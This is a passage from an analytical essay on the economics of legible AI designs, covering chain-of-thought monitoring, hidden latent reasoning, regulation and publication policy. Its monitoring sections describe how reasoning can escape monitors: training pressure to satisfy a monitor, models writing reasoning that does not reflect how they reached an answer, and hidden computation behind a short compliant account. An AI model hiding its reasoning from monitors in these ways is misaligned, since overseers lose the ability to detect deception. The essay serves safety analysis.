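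Tian and colleagues measured a compute ratio of about 0.14 for a mixture of experts compared with a dense model, and the estimate for EMO's rule was about 1.5. If the two effects multiply, a model with both has a ratio of 0.21, so a $1 billion dense run would become a $210 million run, a larger saving than in the 0.8 case. But a company that leaves out the rule would pay only $140 million for the same performance. Its decision depends on the 1.5 ratio, because the alternative is the same design without the legible part. These figures come from different models and are only illustrative.

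The concept labels for bird photographs and the learned curves of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks also worked at least as well without the legible structure.

Separable parts can help legibility too. If a company can add the legible part at the end of training, as in one EMO experiment, the overall ratio might be close to 1.

A learning benefit is hardest to separate from legibility when the readable part produces it. In the parity puzzle, labels for the intermediate steps removed nearly all of the search, and a learner without them would lose that benefit. The reasoning that language models write out before answering is a similar readable part.

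### Written reasoning as a real case

In 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved word problems much more accurately when they wrote out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Developers now train many models to reason this way. Because the steps are in ordinary language, a person or another model can check them for signs of deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the paper.

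This is the closest real example of the 0.8 case. Developers adopted a readable format because it improved performance, without a regulator having to ask for it. The format also gave safety researchers a way to monitor models.

Models still write readable text partly because they need it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that on sufficiently difficult tasks the written steps become a necessary part of the computation, so a developer can't delete them without losing performance. However, the model only needs somewhere to store intermediate results, and that doesn't have to be text.

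In latent reasoning, the model passes some of its internal activations to the next step instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 numbers can carry thousands of bits, so one hidden step might replace several written ones. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes lower cost as the motive for this research.

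Suppose one hidden step replaces five written tokens and costs as much as one of them. A company that spends $1 billion a year generating readable reasoning could get the same answers for $200 million. Readable reasoning would then have a cost ratio of 5, and the company would pay the extra $800 million every year instead of once per training run. Few companies would do that voluntarily, and developers would have the same motive to abandon readable reasoning that they had to adopt it.

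Hidden reasoning might still be possible to monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics problems and in question answering. Hidden reasoning was sometimes no harder to monitor than written reasoning. When the researchers trained monitors on hidden steps translated into words, the monitors caught up on mathematics but not on question answering. With unfamiliar data, monitoring mostly held up for mathematics but got worse for question answering.

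*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning, or intervening in training to keep the reasoning readable. In the example, a translator that cost $100 million a year would still leave the company with $700 million in savings. The company would probably accept that more readily than giving up hidden reasoning, but safety would then depend on the translator's accuracy.

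Reasoning can also become unreadable without anyone choosing a more efficient format. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways. Training may pressure the model to satisfy a monitor, or developers may accidentally let the reasoning influence the grade. Even grading only the final answer can change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. The paper adds a further cause, rewards that don't correctly express what the developers want. The model's performance doesn't have to get worse in any of these cases, so a developer who tracks only performance might not notice.

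*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an inexpensive check in which a language model rates whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. If a company published these ratings, readers could at least see when they declined.

### Rules that require legibility

At a cost ratio of 100, a law requiring all large models to be legible would effectively ban the most capable ones, since a $1 billion training run for a legible model could only match a $10 million run for an ordinary one. Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single authority can enforce the ban. The largest training runs do need such infrastructure, but many people want the technology,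 and the runs take place in several countries.

Companies might also comply in name only. From the 1960s, US nuclear weapons had to have electronic locks. Sandberg cites a report that the military, which resented the locks, may have set the codes to all zeros. An AI company could similarly add a concept layer to its model but send nearly all the information through an unlabelled side channel. Without an agreed measure of legibility, an inspector would struggle to object.

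A rule would probably make the most difference at a ratio of 1.05. Each company might be willing to spend an extra $50 million if its competitors had to spend it too. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on everyone. The rule would therefore have to cover foreign competitors that sell to the same customers. The mortgage requirement already has this effect in one small market, because a lender can't gain an advantage by using a cheaper model that nobody can explain.

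At 0.8, companies would adopt the design even without a rule, so a rule would neither speed up adoption nor slow down AI. The rule would matter only if companies could drop the legible part. In the example with experts, complying would cost $70 million more per run than using the same design without the rule, even though the legible model is far cheaper than a dense one. A regulator who compared it only with the dense model would underestimate how much companies gain by cheating.

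Amodei argued in 2025 that it was too early to make companies inspect their models' internals, because it was not clear what a law should require. He proposed instead requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure does not change the cost ratio, but at a ratio of 1.05 it might still change a company's decision, by letting customers see which companies can explain their models.

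Amodei also supported export controls on chips to China, partly because democracies could use some of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability. Under the formula behind the table, which assumes compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a two-year lead could train legible models that need up to 16 times as much compute without falling behind. Models that need 100 times as much would require a lead of 3.3 years.

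*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a possible requirement for written reasoning, under which an outside verifier would need enough access to confirm that the model reasons in a permitted way, detect deception, and follow the causal chain from the prompt to the answer. Access currently varies by company. Anthropic can return a model's raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI provides only summaries, which it describes as a safety measure. Google shows the full reasoning in its own console but gives outside programs only a cryptographically signed marker.

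Access to the text is not enough for this standard, because models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't match how they reached the answer. If hidden reasoning comes to take less compute, a rule requiring written reasoning could make this mismatch worse, because a company could have its model do most of the work in hidden steps and write a short readable account to comply. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit hidden reasoning or require tests of whether the model can do dangerous tasks without writing out its reasoning.

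### Whether to publish

Researchers can also affect these incentives by deciding what to publish. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there is no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published. They recommended weighing how much each finding helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers would publish findings with little potential to improve capabilities, but first share those with a lot of potential with a small group of trusted people. They expected a few publication decisions to account for most of the impact, so publishing several minor results without harm doesn't show that publishing a major one is safe.

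One researcher they consulted pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable, including bottlenecks and modularity, tend to reduce performance. That is a reason to publish them freely, since a competitor gains little from a design with a cost ratio of 100. Deciding whether to publish is harder when the ratio is below 1, or when a finding about legible models would also speed up ordinary ones.

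Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, supports interpretability research but thinks some of it should eventually be private. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) argues that if the field makes enough progress to matter, it will find serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. Soares would like researchers at different organisations to share such findings among themselves and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares acknowledged that the field did not seem close to that point, that secrecy would slow its growth, and that keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important.

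The commenter 1a3orn replied that Soares underestimated the drawbacks of secrecy. If interpretability depends on a single great insight, a small group might find it in private. But if it depends on good tools, those tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving in four and a half years instead of five if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. By the earlier calculation, safety researchers would have 54 months instead of 60, so the tools would have to make them at least 11% more productive. That seems plausible for tools that work, though public tools would also help the companies that build the models.

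Others in the debate argued that capabilities based on interpretability would be easier to understand, which makes this kind of progress better than trial and error. There is little evidence for this so far. Findings about induction heads contributed to H3 and Mamba, whose layers are no more legible than attention. One participant argued more generally that people can understand a system's components without understanding the system they build from them. The case for interpretability-based progress is stronger for a structural prior than for an isolated finding, because anyone who uses the whole design gets its legibility as well as its speed.

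Amodei is more worried about interpretability arriving too late. In the 2025 essay, Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and predicts that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Amodei thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and therefore that the field had to move faster. Amodei also says that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and that competitors who don't want this should invest in it too. This argument is persuasive if legibility makes products better, but the prospect of a commercial advantage also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods secret.

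*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work has both commercial and safety value, and advises governments and others acting in the public interest to support the work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse. For legible models, this suggests spending public money on designs with a ratio somewhat above 1, which companies have little reason to develop alone. Companies will probably fund designs with a ratio below 1 themselves.

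Keeping a design with a ratio of 0.8 secret would avoid giving every competitor the equivalent of 25% more compute, but it would also leave them building opaque models. A researcher who thinks widespread legibility matters more than two extra months should publish the design and try to show that its speed depends on the parts that make it legible.
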